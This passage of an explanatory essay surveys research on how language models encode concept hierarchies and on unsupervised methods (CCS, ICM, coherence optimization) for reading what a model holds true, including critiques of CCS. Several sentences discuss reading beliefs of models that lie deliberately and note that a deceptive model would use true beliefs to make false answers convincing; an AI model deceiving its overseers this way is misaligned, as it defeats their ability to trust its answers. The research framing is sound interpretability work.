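The animal vector is also orthogonal (at right angles) to the difference between mammal and animal, since 2 − 1 − 1 = 0. This is the central result, and it follows from a general argument. The difference vector raises mammals, lowers other animals and leaves plants alone, so it represents the contrast between mammals and other animals. The animal vector must not affect that contrast, which is subordinate to "animal". Park and colleagues measure angles so that concepts which don't affect each other have orthogonal vectors,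 and the animal vector and the difference vector must therefore be orthogonal. The same holds at each further step down the hierarchy, so the dog vector is the sum of the animal vector, a refinement that picks out mammals and another that picks out dogs, all at right angles to each other.

The orthogonality depends on how angles are measured. Park and colleagues use a measure they call the causal inner product. They approximate it by whitening, which stretches and rotates the token vectors until the vocabulary as a whole has the same spread in every direction. The model's probabilities stay the same if the context vectors undergo a matching change. With ordinary angles on the unwhitened vectors, the orthogonality disappears.

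The vectors for mutually exclusive categories form the corners of a simplex, the shape with the fewest corners for its dimension. Two categories give a line segment, three a triangle and four a tetrahedron. In the example, mammal, bird and reptile are the corners of a triangle with the animal vector at its centre. The argument assumes that the model can assign any probabilities to the three categories, so some direction must make reptiles more likely without changing the relative probabilities of mammals and birds. If the three vectors lay on one line, no direction along that line could do this, so they must form a triangle.

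The simplex is much weaker evidence than the right angles, because three unrelated vectors in a space of 2,048 dimensions practically never lie on one line. Even "dog", "sandwich" and "running", which Park and colleagues mention as an unnatural category, would form a triangle. A simplex is therefore very little evidence about whether the model treats the categories as exclusive.

### The test on WordNet

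WordNet is a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy from general to specific. Park and colleagues matched its concepts to tokens in Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google, and estimated a vector for each concept from the vectors of its tokens. They did the same with Meta's LLaMA-3-8B.

They first checked that the vectors exist. They estimated each concept's vector from 70% of its words and projected the other 30% onto it, scaled so that the theory predicts 1 for words under the concept and 0 for others. The held-out words scored close to 1 and random words close to 0. When the researchers shuffled the token vectors among the words, the held-out words also scored about 0.

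They then added the vector for "animal rather than plant" to the context. This shifted the scores of animal words relative to plant words by 5.1 on average, and those of reptile words relative to mammal words by only −0.06. The second shift had a standard deviation of 1.2, however, and a shift of that size changes the odds between two words by a factor of more than three. The vector can therefore change the odds between a particular reptile word and a particular mammal word considerably, even though the average shift is close to zero. Because the shift is a dot product that is the same for every context, this experiment tests only the token vectors, not how the model arrives at h.

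The main test measures the cosine between a broader concept's vector and the difference between that vector and a narrower concept's vector. The cosines were close to 0 across the hierarchy, which means the two were nearly at right angles.

The near-orthogonality of unrelated vectors in high dimensions cannot by itself explain the result. In 2,048 dimensions, the cosine between two random vectors typically lies within about 0.02 of zero, but this test compares a parent with the child minus that parent. If the parent and child were unrelated and equally long, the cosine would be about −0.7, because the difference includes a negative copy of the parent. Park and colleagues did find values far from zero when they substituted a random concept for the true parent.

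Two online posts raise the objection in different ways. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* points out that the definition of a causal inner product allows one that makes every pair of different vectors orthogonal, and argues that whitening nearly does this. *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models* reports that the orthogonality appears almost everywhere, even where it should not.

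Overlapping word lists can make the broad concept perpendicular to the difference between the narrow and broad concepts, whatever the words mean. Suppose six words have unrelated vectors of equal length, the narrow concept is the average of the first three, and the broad concept is the average of all six. Subtracting the broad concept from the narrow one gives each of the first three words a weight of 1/3 − 1/6 = 1/6 and each of the others −1/6. The broad concept gives all six a weight of 1/6, so the products cancel and the cosine is 0. Park and colleagues make the same calculation, and their shuffled vectors passed the original test.

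They reply by estimating each concept from a separate random 70% of its words, so that the narrow list no longer lies wholly inside the broad one. The cosines for the real vectors stayed near 0, while those for the shuffled vectors moved to about −0.2. Averaging predicts roughly this value for meaningless lists, with −0.16 if the narrow concept has a quarter of the broad one's words and −0.24 if it has half. The real cosines stayed near 0 because words of one kind share a common part, which a different sample of words also picks up. This answers the objection about nonsense categories, but the evidence for a meaningful hierarchy is the gap between 0 and −0.2, which is much smaller than the gap between the true parents and the random ones.

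### Geometry from word counts

Even if the pattern reflects meaning, it may not arise from the model's need to control concepts separately. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, derive it from how often words appear near each other. They start from word2vec, a much simpler method from 2013 that gives each word one vector based on its neighbours in text. In their idealised version, the dot product of two word vectors equals a measure of how much more often the words occur together than chance would predict.

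They found that this measure falls off roughly exponentially with the number of steps between two words in WordNet. For a small hierarchy of organisms, the fitted curve is 1.967 · e^(−1.235d), where d is the number of steps. The curve gives 0.17 for "bird" and "fish", which are two steps apart, and 0.01 for "bird" and "flower", which are four steps apart.

The hierarchy then appears in the directions along which the vectors vary most. With only "bird", "fish", "flower" and "tree", the variance along the contrast between animals and plants is 1.967 + 0.17 − 2 · 0.01 ≈ 2.11, while along the contrast between birds and fish it is 1.967 − 0.17 ≈ 1.80. The coarse division comes first because the 0.17 term, which links words in the same category, adds to its variance. Nava and Wyart prove that this order, from coarse to fine, holds for any regular binary tree in which co-occurrence is positive and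 falls with distance. They confirmed it in word2vec vectors and in Gemma-2B's token vectors, using thousands of small trees sampled from WordNet.

Nava and Wyart also ran Park and colleagues' test, including the 70% sampling, on vectors built only from the fitted curve. The cosines were again close to 0, but far from 0 when the parents were shuffled. The right angles therefore don't show that a model has a special mechanism for hierarchy. They conclude that the organisation may be useful to the model but doesn't arise because it is useful.

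Such an origin does not by itself make the geometry less of a representation. A language model can learn about dogs and mammals only from patterns in text, and writers put related words together partly because the things are related. Only experiments on the model can show whether it uses the structure, wherever the structure came from. The derivation also leaves out ambiguous words and does not explain how training produces the pattern in a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models.

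The more serious difficulty is that co-occurrence reflects distance in a hierarchy, which is the same from "dog" to "mammal" as from "mammal" to "dog", whereas containment runs only one way. The theoretical vectors carry some trace of depth, but in the orthogonality test most of the information about which concept is broader comes from the WordNet word lists that the researchers supply. Closeness in text also cannot distinguish containment from the part-whole relation, because wheels co-occur with cars too. The geometry seems to be good evidence that a model groups words by kind, but much weaker evidence that it encodes "every A is a B".

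### Inside the network

Park and colleagues' method works only for the final layer and for concepts expressed in single tokens. Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) studied intermediate layers and names spanning several tokens, such as "Babe Ruth", in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*. They used hierarchies of places, people, organisations, organisms and research topics. For each level of each hierarchy, they approximated the model's computation from a child ("Osaka") to its parent ("Japan") with a linear map, then inverted the map to get a vector for each parent. To predict a new name's parent, they chose the parent whose vector had the largest dot product with the name's activations.

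With Llama 3.1 8B, the readings' accuracy at identifying the right parent ranged from 52% for research topics to 93% for organisations. The test items came from branches left out of training, such as Asia and Africa for places.

The researchers also subtracted the vector for the true parent from the activations, added the vector for another, and counted a success if the model then gave the new parent a higher probability. For Llama 3.1 8B, this worked in 35% to 67% of cases, depending on the subject. It changed the country for the town of Silvassa from "India" to "Japan" but failed to change LeBron James's sport to tennis. These results are evidence that models use some of this structure in their computation, which the test on token vectors could not show. But a model may not use a relation that can be read from its activations. On organisms, the readings for Qwen3 14B were right 80% of the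 time, while interventions succeeded only 12% of the time.

Hierarchy also takes a different form in each subject. Maps learned on one subject often worked fairly well for reading another, but interventions across subjects mostly failed. Llama's vectors for places and for people had a similar overall shape but lay in different parts of the activation space. This evidence supports the geometric view in general, but none of it tests orthogonality, so it doesn't confirm the right angles in the middle layers.

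Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, compared the weight vectors of probes directly. Moral Foundations Theory, from psychology, divides moral concerns into six kinds, such as care, fairness and loyalty. For each kind, Reblitz-Richardson trained a linear probe on small open models, using sentences that raise the concern and matched neutral sentences. The average cosine between the six weight vectors was 0.26, compared with 0.013 for probes trained the same way on non-moral concepts.

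A shared parent would produce this pattern. If each vector is the sum of a common "moral" part and its own refinement, and the refinements are at right angles to the common part and to each other, a cosine of 0.26 means that the common part makes up 26% of the squared length. Each probe has 2,049 parameters but was trained on only 64 examples, so its direction is noisy. Noise of this kind pulls cosines towards zero, so it would not produce a positive average. A common emotional tone could produce one, and Reblitz-Richardson has not ruled that out.

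The probe vectors showed no sign of the theory's finer structure, which groups the six concerns into three that protect individuals and three that bind groups. However, the test could not have reached the usual threshold of 0.05, because there are only ten ways to split six items into two groups of three, which makes the smallest possible p-value 0.10. The six vectors also spread over five dimensions, as the corners of a simplex would, even though concerns such as care and loyalty are not mutually exclusive. Many of the study's own sentences describe dilemmas that involve two concerns at once.

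### Parts and wholes at three levels

Park and colleagues' theorem covers only containment, so it makes no prediction about parts and wholes. Proietti and Lenci (2025), in *The quasi-semantic competence of LLMs*, examined the part-whole relation by asking models questions, comparing the probabilities of sentences, and looking for a "part of" direction among the word vectors. They concentrated on antisymmetry, the rule that if a wheel is part of a car, then a car is not part of a wheel. Their models, LLaMA 2 with 7 billion parameters (2023) and GPT-4, are well behind current ones, so the comparison between methods will stay relevant longer than the scores.

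In the questioning, a model got credit for a pair only if it accepted "the wheel is a part of the car" and rejected the reverse. On pairs from ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge, GPT-4 passed for 69% when asked a question and 66% when asked to judge a statement. Both versions of LLaMA 2 did much worse. The chat models were far better at listing parts. About 93% of the parts LLaMA 2 named were correct, as were 97.5% of a sample of GPT-4's. But when the researchers turned GPT-4's lists into questions, it passed the two-way test for only 81% of the pairs.

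For the second method, Proietti and Lenci compared the probability LLaMA 2 gave to each true sentence with the probability it gave to the reversed sentence. The true sentence was more probable in about 75% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. With meaningless pairs, such as zebras and tables, the result was near 50%, so the form of the sentence alone does not explain the 75%.

To find a direction, they subtracted the vector of each whole from the vector of its part and averaged the differences over 1,742 pairs, leaving out the pair under test. If the model encoded "part of" as one direction, nearly all the differences should point along it. Between 69% and 73% had a positive dot product with the average, and only 10% to 14% had a larger dot product than the highest random pair. Park's earlier study of 27 relations also found that part-whole was the only one without a linear encoding,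 based on only 13 pairs.

Using a separate direction for each kind of object worked much better. Pairs from vehicles had an average dot product of 33 with the vehicle direction and about −2 to −1 with the directions for mammals, buildings and birds. Proietti and Lenci infer that the models encode "part of a vehicle" and "part of a bird" but no general part-whole relation. But some of the alignment within each class may be an artefact. The 51 vehicle pairs came from only seven vehicles, so the same few word vectors recur in the averaged direction and in the pairs used to test it.

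The results differ across the three levels. LLaMA 2 usually gave the true sentence a higher probability, yet it often failed to reject the reversed sentence when asked. Chat training changed how the model answered but made little difference to its sentence probabilities or word vectors. The vocabulary had no single "part of" direction despite the 75% success on sentences, so either the class-specific directions are enough or the model computes the relation in its middle layers, which Proietti and Lenci did not examine. A missing direction is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks a relation. Proietti and Lenci tested GPT-4 only by questioning it, so it is unknown whether its geometry was also better.

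### From fixed vectors to readings on one input

If the geometry were perfect, would the readings obey containment on every input? For Park and colleagues' own concepts, they trivially would at the output, because every mammal word is also on the list of animal words, so the check cannot fail.

Separate probes can violate logical relations even when their vectors are exactly as the theorem requires. Suppose two linear probes use the animal vector (1, 1, 1) and the mammal vector (3, 0, 0) from the example as weights, with the added constants set to 0. An input with activations (1, −1, −1) gets a raw score of −1 for animal and 3 for mammal. The sigmoid turns these into 0.27 and 0.95, a violation of 0.68. Mutual exclusion can also be violated, since activations of (1, 1, 0) give 0.95 for both mammal and bird.

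Different constants would not help in general. Moving the activations along the difference between the mammal and animal vectors raises the mammal score but leaves the animal score unchanged, because that difference is orthogonal to the animal vector. Moving far enough makes the mammal score exceed the animal score, so the orthogonality that is supposed to encode containment guarantees that some activations violate it. Two linear probes can satisfy containment for every possible activation only if they have the same weights. Whether real inputs ever produce activations that violate containment has to be tested empirically, because it can't be determined from the angles between the vectors.

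Some of Sakata and colleagues' readings contradict each other across levels. For the Chinese city of Leping, the readings from Llama 3.1 8B were India at the first level, Eastern Asia at the second and Asia at the third, but India is not in Eastern Asia. For "dolphin", they were cetacean and then fish, but cetaceans are mammals. The researchers removed cases that the model got wrong in a multiple-choice test, so ignorance is an unlikely explanation. They learned a separate map for each level, and the method does not force the readings at different levels to agree, so the conflict could lie in the activations or in the maps.

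Even which concepts fall under which others can be only partly recovered from the vectors. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) infers that one concept falls under another when it projects strongly onto the other's attributes. Its best F1 score against WordNet was 77.1%, for animals. That is well above the random baseline but leaves many errors, even though the test covers only general facts, such as which animals are mammals, and not individual inputs.

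## The case that consistency can identify what a model holds true

The checks described so far start from concepts that researchers can label, then test whether the readings obey a rule. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) started instead from the rule that a statement and its negation have opposite truth values. They then searched a language model's activations, without using labels, for a direction that obeys this rule. If this approach works, consistency can help researchers find out what a model holds true, even on questions that no human can answer, as well as expose errors.

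### Why avoid human labels

A language model trained to imitate human text may repeat common misconceptions, and one trained on human ratings may give false answers that the raters don't catch. Probes trained on labelled statements have a similar weakness because people supply the labels. A probe may learn "what a human would call true", which matches the truth on every example the labellers got right. There are no reliable labels for questions beyond the labellers' abilities.

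Burns sees another advantage in not using labels. A supervised method depends on human knowledge, so its success on easy questions is weak evidence that it will work on questions humans can't answer. An unsupervised method doesn't depend on labellers in this way, so its success on questions we can check is stronger evidence that it will work on the ones we can't.

The approach depends on a guess by Burns and colleagues that few features in a language model, other than truth, switch value when a statement is negated. A feature for truth must have different values for "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", while a feature for "mentions a city" has the same value for both. The main objection is a later proof that arbitrary features can also pass their test.

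Burns accepts that a future model might represent both what is true and what people would say is true, but expects it to have few such truth-like features, so that further tests could tell them apart. For example, on a question that only the model can answer, the feature for human opinion should give a probability near 50%, while the feature for truth should give a confident answer.

### Contrast-Consistent Search

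The method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), starts with a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The researchers run both texts through the model and record the activations at the last token.

The two texts differ most obviously in their endings, "Yes" and "No". A probe that detected only this difference would give 1 to every "Yes" text and 0 to every "No" text. It would satisfy the negation rule perfectly without containing any information about cats. The researchers therefore normalise the activations by subtracting the average "Yes" activation from each "Yes" activation, and likewise for "No".

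Suppose that, along one direction, true "Yes" texts have a value of 6 and false ones 4, while true "No" texts have −4 and false ones −6. If half the texts in each group are true, the group averages are 5 and −5. Subtracting each group's average gives every true text a value of 1 and every false text −1, leaving only the difference between true and false. But if "Yes" were always the right answer, the averages would be 6 and −6, and subtracting them would give every text a value of 0.

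Burns and colleagues used balanced data, which real applications may not have. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) trained CCS on solutions to school mathematics problems. It did much worse than on balanced data when all the training solutions were correct, as expected from the arithmetic, but surprisingly it did at least about as well when they were all incorrect. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that even after normalisation removes the difference between "Yes" and "No", the next most prominent difference need not be knowledge.

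CCS then fits a linear probe with a sigmoid, like the probes described earlier, but with a different training objective. If p⁺ is the probe's value for the "Yes" text and p⁻ its value for the "No" text, the loss for the pair is

L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The first term is the consistency loss, which is zero when the two values add up to 1. The second is the confidence loss, which is zero when at least one of the values is 0. Training adjusts the weights to minimize the average loss over all pairs.

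| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first row uses the earlier readings for "this is a dog" and "this is not a dog". Their violation of 0.2 gives a consistency loss of 0.2² = 0.04, and the smaller reading gives a confidence loss of 0.3² = 0.09. CCS answers the question by averaging p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which gives (0.9 + 0.7) / 2 = 0.8, or "yes".

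The second and third rows show why the loss needs both terms. A probe that always returns 0.5 has no consistency loss, and one that always returns 0 has no confidence loss. A probe that ignores its input has a total loss of at least 0.2, which it reaches by always returning 0.4. CCS therefore penalises this kind of probe, which satisfied every constraint in the earlier examples.

The last two rows have the same loss, so the search can separate statements into two groups but can't identify which group is true. Burns and colleagues tried both labellings on the test set and kept the more accurate one, which uses the correct answers, but only to make a single choice. They also describe a way to choose without the correct answers. If two statements fall into opposite groups, one of them is false, so the statement that joins them with "and" must also be false. The group that contains the joint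 statement is the false one, provided the model can evaluate conjunctions.

### What the search found

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six language models and ten datasets, which covered sentiment, topics, entailment, story endings and general questions. They left one model, T0, out of the averages because it had already been trained on nine of the datasets. CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy on the other five. Asking the models directly gave 67.2%, after their answers were adjusted so that each option came up half the time. A probe trained on the correct labels reached 83.7%, so CCS closed about a quarter of the gap between direct asking and supervised probing.

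The models are old and weak by current standards, and the gains were uneven. CCS raised accuracy from 58.8% to 71.5% on T5 but lowered it from 64.3% to 62.1% on RoBERTa. CCS matters because it showed that unlabelled activations could yield answers with accuracy well above chance.

Three further experiments tested whether CCS finds something more general than the model's own answers. In the first, the researchers put absurd questions and answers before each prompt, such as an explanation that a telescope works because the eye emits beams that reflect back into it. This lowered the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the accuracy of CCS on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. The activations therefore still held information that was missing from the answers. It's less clear that the model "knew better" while imitating falsehoods, because a prefix with correct answers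 had a similar effect. The result also depended on which part of the network the activations came from. With activations from the second half, which produces the output, CCS accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5%.

The second experiment used a version of DeBERTa in a format where its outputs had little to do with the question. CCS classified Amazon reviews as positive or negative with 93.7% accuracy, compared with 71.6% for a method based on the outputs.

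The third experiment trained CCS on one dataset and tested it on others. A probe trained only on the Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy across the datasets, slightly more than probes trained and tested on the same dataset. A direction that only captured which answer was common in one dataset should not transfer this well, so the result is some evidence for a shared representation related to truth.

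Burns and colleagues say the method works only if the model can evaluate a statement and does so while processing it. They did not test models that lie deliberately, though reading beliefs from activations would be especially useful for such models.

### Labels that fit together

CCS uses only the relation between a statement and its negation. Checking more relations should let fewer false labellings pass the consistency test. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea in internal coherence maximization (ICM), which searches for a whole set of labels that fit together.

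Four claims illustrate how consistency can identify what a model holds true: lying is more harmless than honesty, cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and the reverse of each. There are 16 ways to label the claims true or false. Logic requires exactly one claim in each opposing pair to be true, which leaves four. A language model that associates honesty with writing correct code can more easily predict one pair's labels from the other's if honesty and correct code are both labelled more harmless or both labelled less harmless, which leaves two. The model's understanding of the word "harmless" then favours the labelling in which both are more harmless.

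The method scores a set of labels D with

U(D) = α · P(D) − I(D)

P(D) is mutual predictability. For each example, Wen and colleagues show the model all the other labelled examples and record the logarithm of the probability it gives to the missing label. They then add up the results. I(D) counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same problem both labelled "true". The constant α sets the balance between the two parts, and they usually start with α = 50.

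At that setting, contradictions lower the score very little. Raising the probability of a single label from 0.90 to 0.95 adds 50 · ln(0.95/0.90) ≈ 2.7 to the score, while a contradictory pair subtracts 2 if it is counted in both orders. Unsurprisingly, maximising the score alone left many contradictions. Wen and colleagues added a separate step that repairs them directly.

Trying every combination of labels is impossible for thousands of examples, so ICM builds up the set gradually:

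1. Give random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. Pick another example, or revisit an old one, and give it the label that the model considers most likely given all the others.
3. Look for contradictions, and relabel each contradictory pair in the consistent way that gives the highest score.
4. Keep the change if the score rises. If it falls, keep the change only with a probability that shrinks with the size of the fall and as the search goes on.

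The last step lets the search escape a set of labels that no single change would improve. ICM needed about two to four steps per example. Wen and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama models on the resulting labels and compared them with CCS probes and with models fine-tuned on existing labels.

| Task | ICM | Existing labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to mathematics problems | 77.0% | 78.1% | 67.0% |
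| Judging answers about common misconceptions | 90.9% | 92.0% | 63.0% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 68.0% | 65.5% | 53.0% |

The existing labels were correct answers for the first two tasks and single human judgements for the third. Without training, the models scored between 48% and 60%. ICM also did well on a task that people find hard, guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote. It reached 79.7%, compared with 80.5% for training on correct labels and about 60% for human annotators. Burns was motivated by cases like this, where human labels would have limited the model's performance.

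ICM is less directly comparable to CCS than it appears in the table, because ICM fine-tunes the whole model or a large set of added weights, while CCS fits one linear probe to fixed activations. ICM also uses the model's predictions, which Burns and colleagues deliberately avoided. ICM's success shows that a model can supply good labels for itself, but gives little evidence about whether the model's activations contain a separate representation of truth.

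Logical consistency also mattered less than the method's name implies. When Wen and colleagues removed the contradiction term and the repairs, accuracy on the misconceptions task fell only moderately, but on the task of choosing between replies, the search almost always gave every example the same label. They conclude that the method's performance comes mostly from mutual predictability, and that the logical rules mainly rule out such trivial solutions. They suspect that mutual predictability also enforces many probabilistic relations that nobody could write down as rules.

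The errors in ICM's labels seem to follow the model's own view of the task. Wen and colleagues randomly changed correct labels to make a second set with the same accuracy, which worked much less well as examples for the model. If ICM's errors were random, the two sets should have worked equally well.

The method can find only concepts that are already prominent in the model. In one test, the "better" of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun. ICM did no better than chance, because that rule had nothing to do with the model's idea of a good poem. More worryingly, the search may find a prominent concept other than the intended one. Canavan and colleagues tested CCS and a simpler relative of ICM that repeatedly feeds the model its own labels as examples. They report that this relative is about as accurate as ICM and takes much less compute. When the task was to judge whether political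 statements were factually correct, both methods produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy.

Wen and colleagues also used a version of ICM to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet, a 2025 model from Anthropic. They labelled 5,000 pairs of replies without human help, trained a reward model on them, and used it to train the assistant. On average, the assistant scored as well as one trained with human labels, with higher scores for chat and safety and lower ones for mathematics and code. The scores came from another Anthropic reward model, so they are stronger evidence of practical usefulness than of truthfulness.

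### Why fitting together might make answers more accurate

A set of false answers can also fit together, so ICM's accuracy needs an explanation. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) proposes one. Unlike the earlier definition, "coherence" here means the log probability that a model gives to a whole set of answers, predicting each from the ones before it. ICM's mutual predictability is closely related, but the model predicts each answer from all the others.

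In their example, 30% of people have mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. The rest are split evenly, at 17.5% each, between four combinations: mustard or another sauce on burgers, with ketchup or another sauce on fries. If each food is considered separately, mustard is a better guess than mayonnaise for burgers (35% against 30%), and ketchup is a better guess for fries. But mayonnaise on both is the most likely pair. A search over whole sets of answers can therefore choose differently from a model that answers each question separately.

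The link to accuracy comes from description length. An answer set with probability 0.3 takes −log₂(0.3) ≈ 1.74 bits to describe, and one with probability 0.175 takes about 2.51 bits. Qiu and colleagues prove that if a researcher has N correct labels, an answer set's accuracy on those questions is a better guide to its accuracy on all of them when its description is short. With probability 1 − δ, the two accuracies differ by at most

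√[(2B + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N]

where B is the description length in bits. With 5,000 labels and δ = 0.05, the limit is about 0.20 for an answer set that takes 200 bits, and about 0.63 for one that takes 2,000. A search that favours short descriptions is therefore less likely to settle on answers that fit the labelled cases by luck.

This guarantee assumes some labelled answers, and Qiu and colleagues offer only a conjecture about when the search works without any. The guarantee is also useful only if the correct answers have a short description under the model's probabilities, which requires the model to closely approximate the process that generates correct answers. On this account, pretraining on large amounts of human text supplies the supervision that labels would otherwise provide.

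That explains why ICM does well on ordinary mathematics and common misconceptions, but it is a problem for Burns's hope of going beyond human knowledge. If most texts on a subject share a mistake, the answers that are easiest to predict from each other may repeat it.

### Probabilities from the rule for opposites

Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints*, also use a model's activations, and apply the rule that the probabilities of an event and its opposite sum to 1. They asked Gemma 2 (9 billion parameters) 1,728 questions about dice, such as the chance of rolling a 5 on a six-sided die, and the opposite of each question. Dice have known probabilities, so the researchers could check accuracy as well as coherence.

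The researchers trained a variational autoencoder on the last token's activations from the final layer. One of its two networks compressed the activations into ten numbers, and the other reconstructed the activations from those numbers. Training alternated between two tasks. In the first, the networks reconstructed the activations for each question. In the second, the researchers reversed the sign of the first of the ten numbers, and the networks had to produce the activations for the opposite question.

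Both tasks can succeed only if the first number captures what changes between a question and its opposite and the other nine hold what stays the same. Zhu and colleagues treat the first number, z, as log odds and convert it to a probability with the sigmoid. If z is 2.2, the event has a probability of 0.9, and reversing the sign gives 0.1 for its opposite.

These two values add up to 1 by construction, so they can't serve as a test. The researchers instead fed each question and its opposite to the trained network separately, so the two results need not add up to 1. The table gives the results for 480 questions they held back from training. Incoherence is the average distance of the sum from 1, and the last column is the average squared distance from the true probability.

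| Source of the probabilities | Incoherence | Correlation with true values | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's stated answers | 0.137 | 0.73 | 0.093 |
| Stated answers, rescaled to add up to 1 | 0.002 | 0.71 | 0.101 |
| Recovered from activations | 0.038 | 0.73 | 0.101 |
| Recovered without the sign reversal | 0.346 | 0.72 | 0.114 |
| Supervised linear probe | 0.854 | −0.13 | 0.465 |

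The recovered probabilities were much more coherent than the model's stated answers and about as accurate, although the networks were given neither the true values nor the stated answers. Only the first of the ten numbers moved in opposite directions for opposite questions. These results are good evidence that a rule of probability can help locate a meaningful quantity in the activations.

But greater coherence did not clearly improve accuracy. The version without the sign reversal was far less coherent but had nearly the same correlation with the true values, so the rule mostly improved how the probabilities fit together. Dividing each stated answer by the pair's total also made the answers coherent, without using the model's internals.

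The linear probe's failure is weak evidence against supervised probing in general. Gemma 2's activations have 3,584 dimensions at this model size, and there were only 3,456 training questions, including the opposites. A probe with more weights than training examples can fit its training data perfectly without learning anything that generalizes to new questions.

### Four conditions for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein give coherence a more limited role. They propose that a representation counts as belief-like to the extent that it meets four conditions: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. They require all four because each condition alone admits representations that are clearly not belief-like.

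Accuracy means that the readings should mostly be right on subjects where we expect the model to know the answers. Beliefs can only explain why a language model performs well if many of them are true. But researchers can only test accuracy on settled questions, which excludes much of philosophy, economics and the future. On settled questions, truth coincides with other properties, such as being easy to verify online. Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier examined probes by Azaria and Mitchell that scored over 80% on common facts. When they added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, because the probes had learned something that matched truth only in affirmative sentences.

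Coherence would have exposed this problem, and researchers can test it on questions whose answers nobody knows. Herrmann and Levinstein ask that the readings be consistent between a statement and its negation, extend to combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author", and stay the same when a sentence changes its wording but not its meaning. "The cup is to the right of the dog" should get the same reading as "the dog is to the left of the cup", because otherwise it is hard to say what the model believes about the cup.

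Even perfect coherence would not be enough to identify what a model holds true. The statements true in some other possible world are consistent with one another, though many of them are false in ours. A representation of that world would pass every logical test and fail only on accuracy. Herrmann and Levinstein criticise CCS for this reason, and also report that it gave fragile results with negated sentences. They object to coherence as the only criterion, so researchers could still use CCS to find candidates and then test them by other means.

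Uniformity means that the same method of reading should work across subjects. A direction that marks true statements about cities but not about numbers would reveal little about what a model believes on a new subject. Burns and colleagues found transfer between datasets, which supports uniformity, but Marks and Tegmark found different truth directions for affirmative and negated statements about cities, which counts against it. Herrmann and Levinstein regard uniformity as the most practical of the conditions, because what counts as the same method depends on the tools available. For example, a model might evaluate "A and B" in a later layer than A or B alone, and a method that accounted for this could still be uniform.

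The fourth condition, use, requires the model to rely on the representation to produce its output. A probe can be accurate and coherent across many subjects while reading information that the model ignores. Researchers can test for use by changing the activations along the supposed truth direction and checking how the output changes. If they push "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, and the model then recommends a newspaper for a walk in the rain, the direction probably plays the role of a belief. Marks and Tegmark ran such interventions on models asked whether a statement was true, but the main experiments on CCS, ICM and the dice questions did not include any.

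Use is also hard to test beyond such simple cases, because the effect of a belief depends on the model's goal. True beliefs help an honest model answer correctly, but a deceptive model uses them to make its false answers convincing. A researcher who looked only for more truthful output would miss the deceptive model's beliefs.

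## The case that consistency leaves truth undetermined

Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) assumes that few features in a language model, apart from truth, switch value between a statement and its negation. A team at Google DeepMind spent a long time trying to build a deception detector on CCS, then gave up. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues explain why in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023). They prove that any yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy the CCS loss perfectly, and they report experiments in which CCS found properties unrelated to the right answers.

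### Any property can have zero loss

Take any property that a question either has or lacks, such as containing the letter z. Let h(q) be 1 if question q has the property and 0 if it doesn't. Now define a probe that gives the "Yes" text for q the value p⁺ = h(q) and the "No" text the value p⁻ = 1 − h(q). Both terms of the CCS loss are then zero:

Consistency: [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² = [h(q) − h(q)]² = 0

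Confidence: [min(p⁺, p⁻)]² = [min(h(q), 1 − h(q))]² = 0

The second line holds because h(q) is 0 or 1, so one of the two values is always 0. CCS computes the answer h(q) from these two values, so the probe answers "yes" to "Are zebras mammals?" and "no" to "Are cats mammals?", with a perfect loss.

The letter z is in both texts of the zebra pair, so it would fail the test on its own, as Burns and colleagues expected of such features. The probe passes because it combines the letter with the ending. It gives 1 to texts that have a z and end in "Yes" and to texts that have no z and end in "No", so its output switches when the ending does. The same method works for any labelling. A set of 1,000 questions has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible labellings, each with a probe that has zero loss.

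A second theorem covers imperfect probes. A probe can be made to match any chosen labelling by replacing both of its readings with 1 minus the reading wherever its verdict differs from that labelling. For example, readings of 0.9 and 0.3, which mean "yes", become 0.1 and 0.7, which mean "no". The pairs add up to 1.2 and 0.8, both 0.2 away from 1, so the consistency loss is the same. The original confidence loss would change, because it is low only when a reading is near 0. Farquhar and colleagues use a symmetric version that is also low when a reading is near 1, and it gives 0.01 for both pairs.

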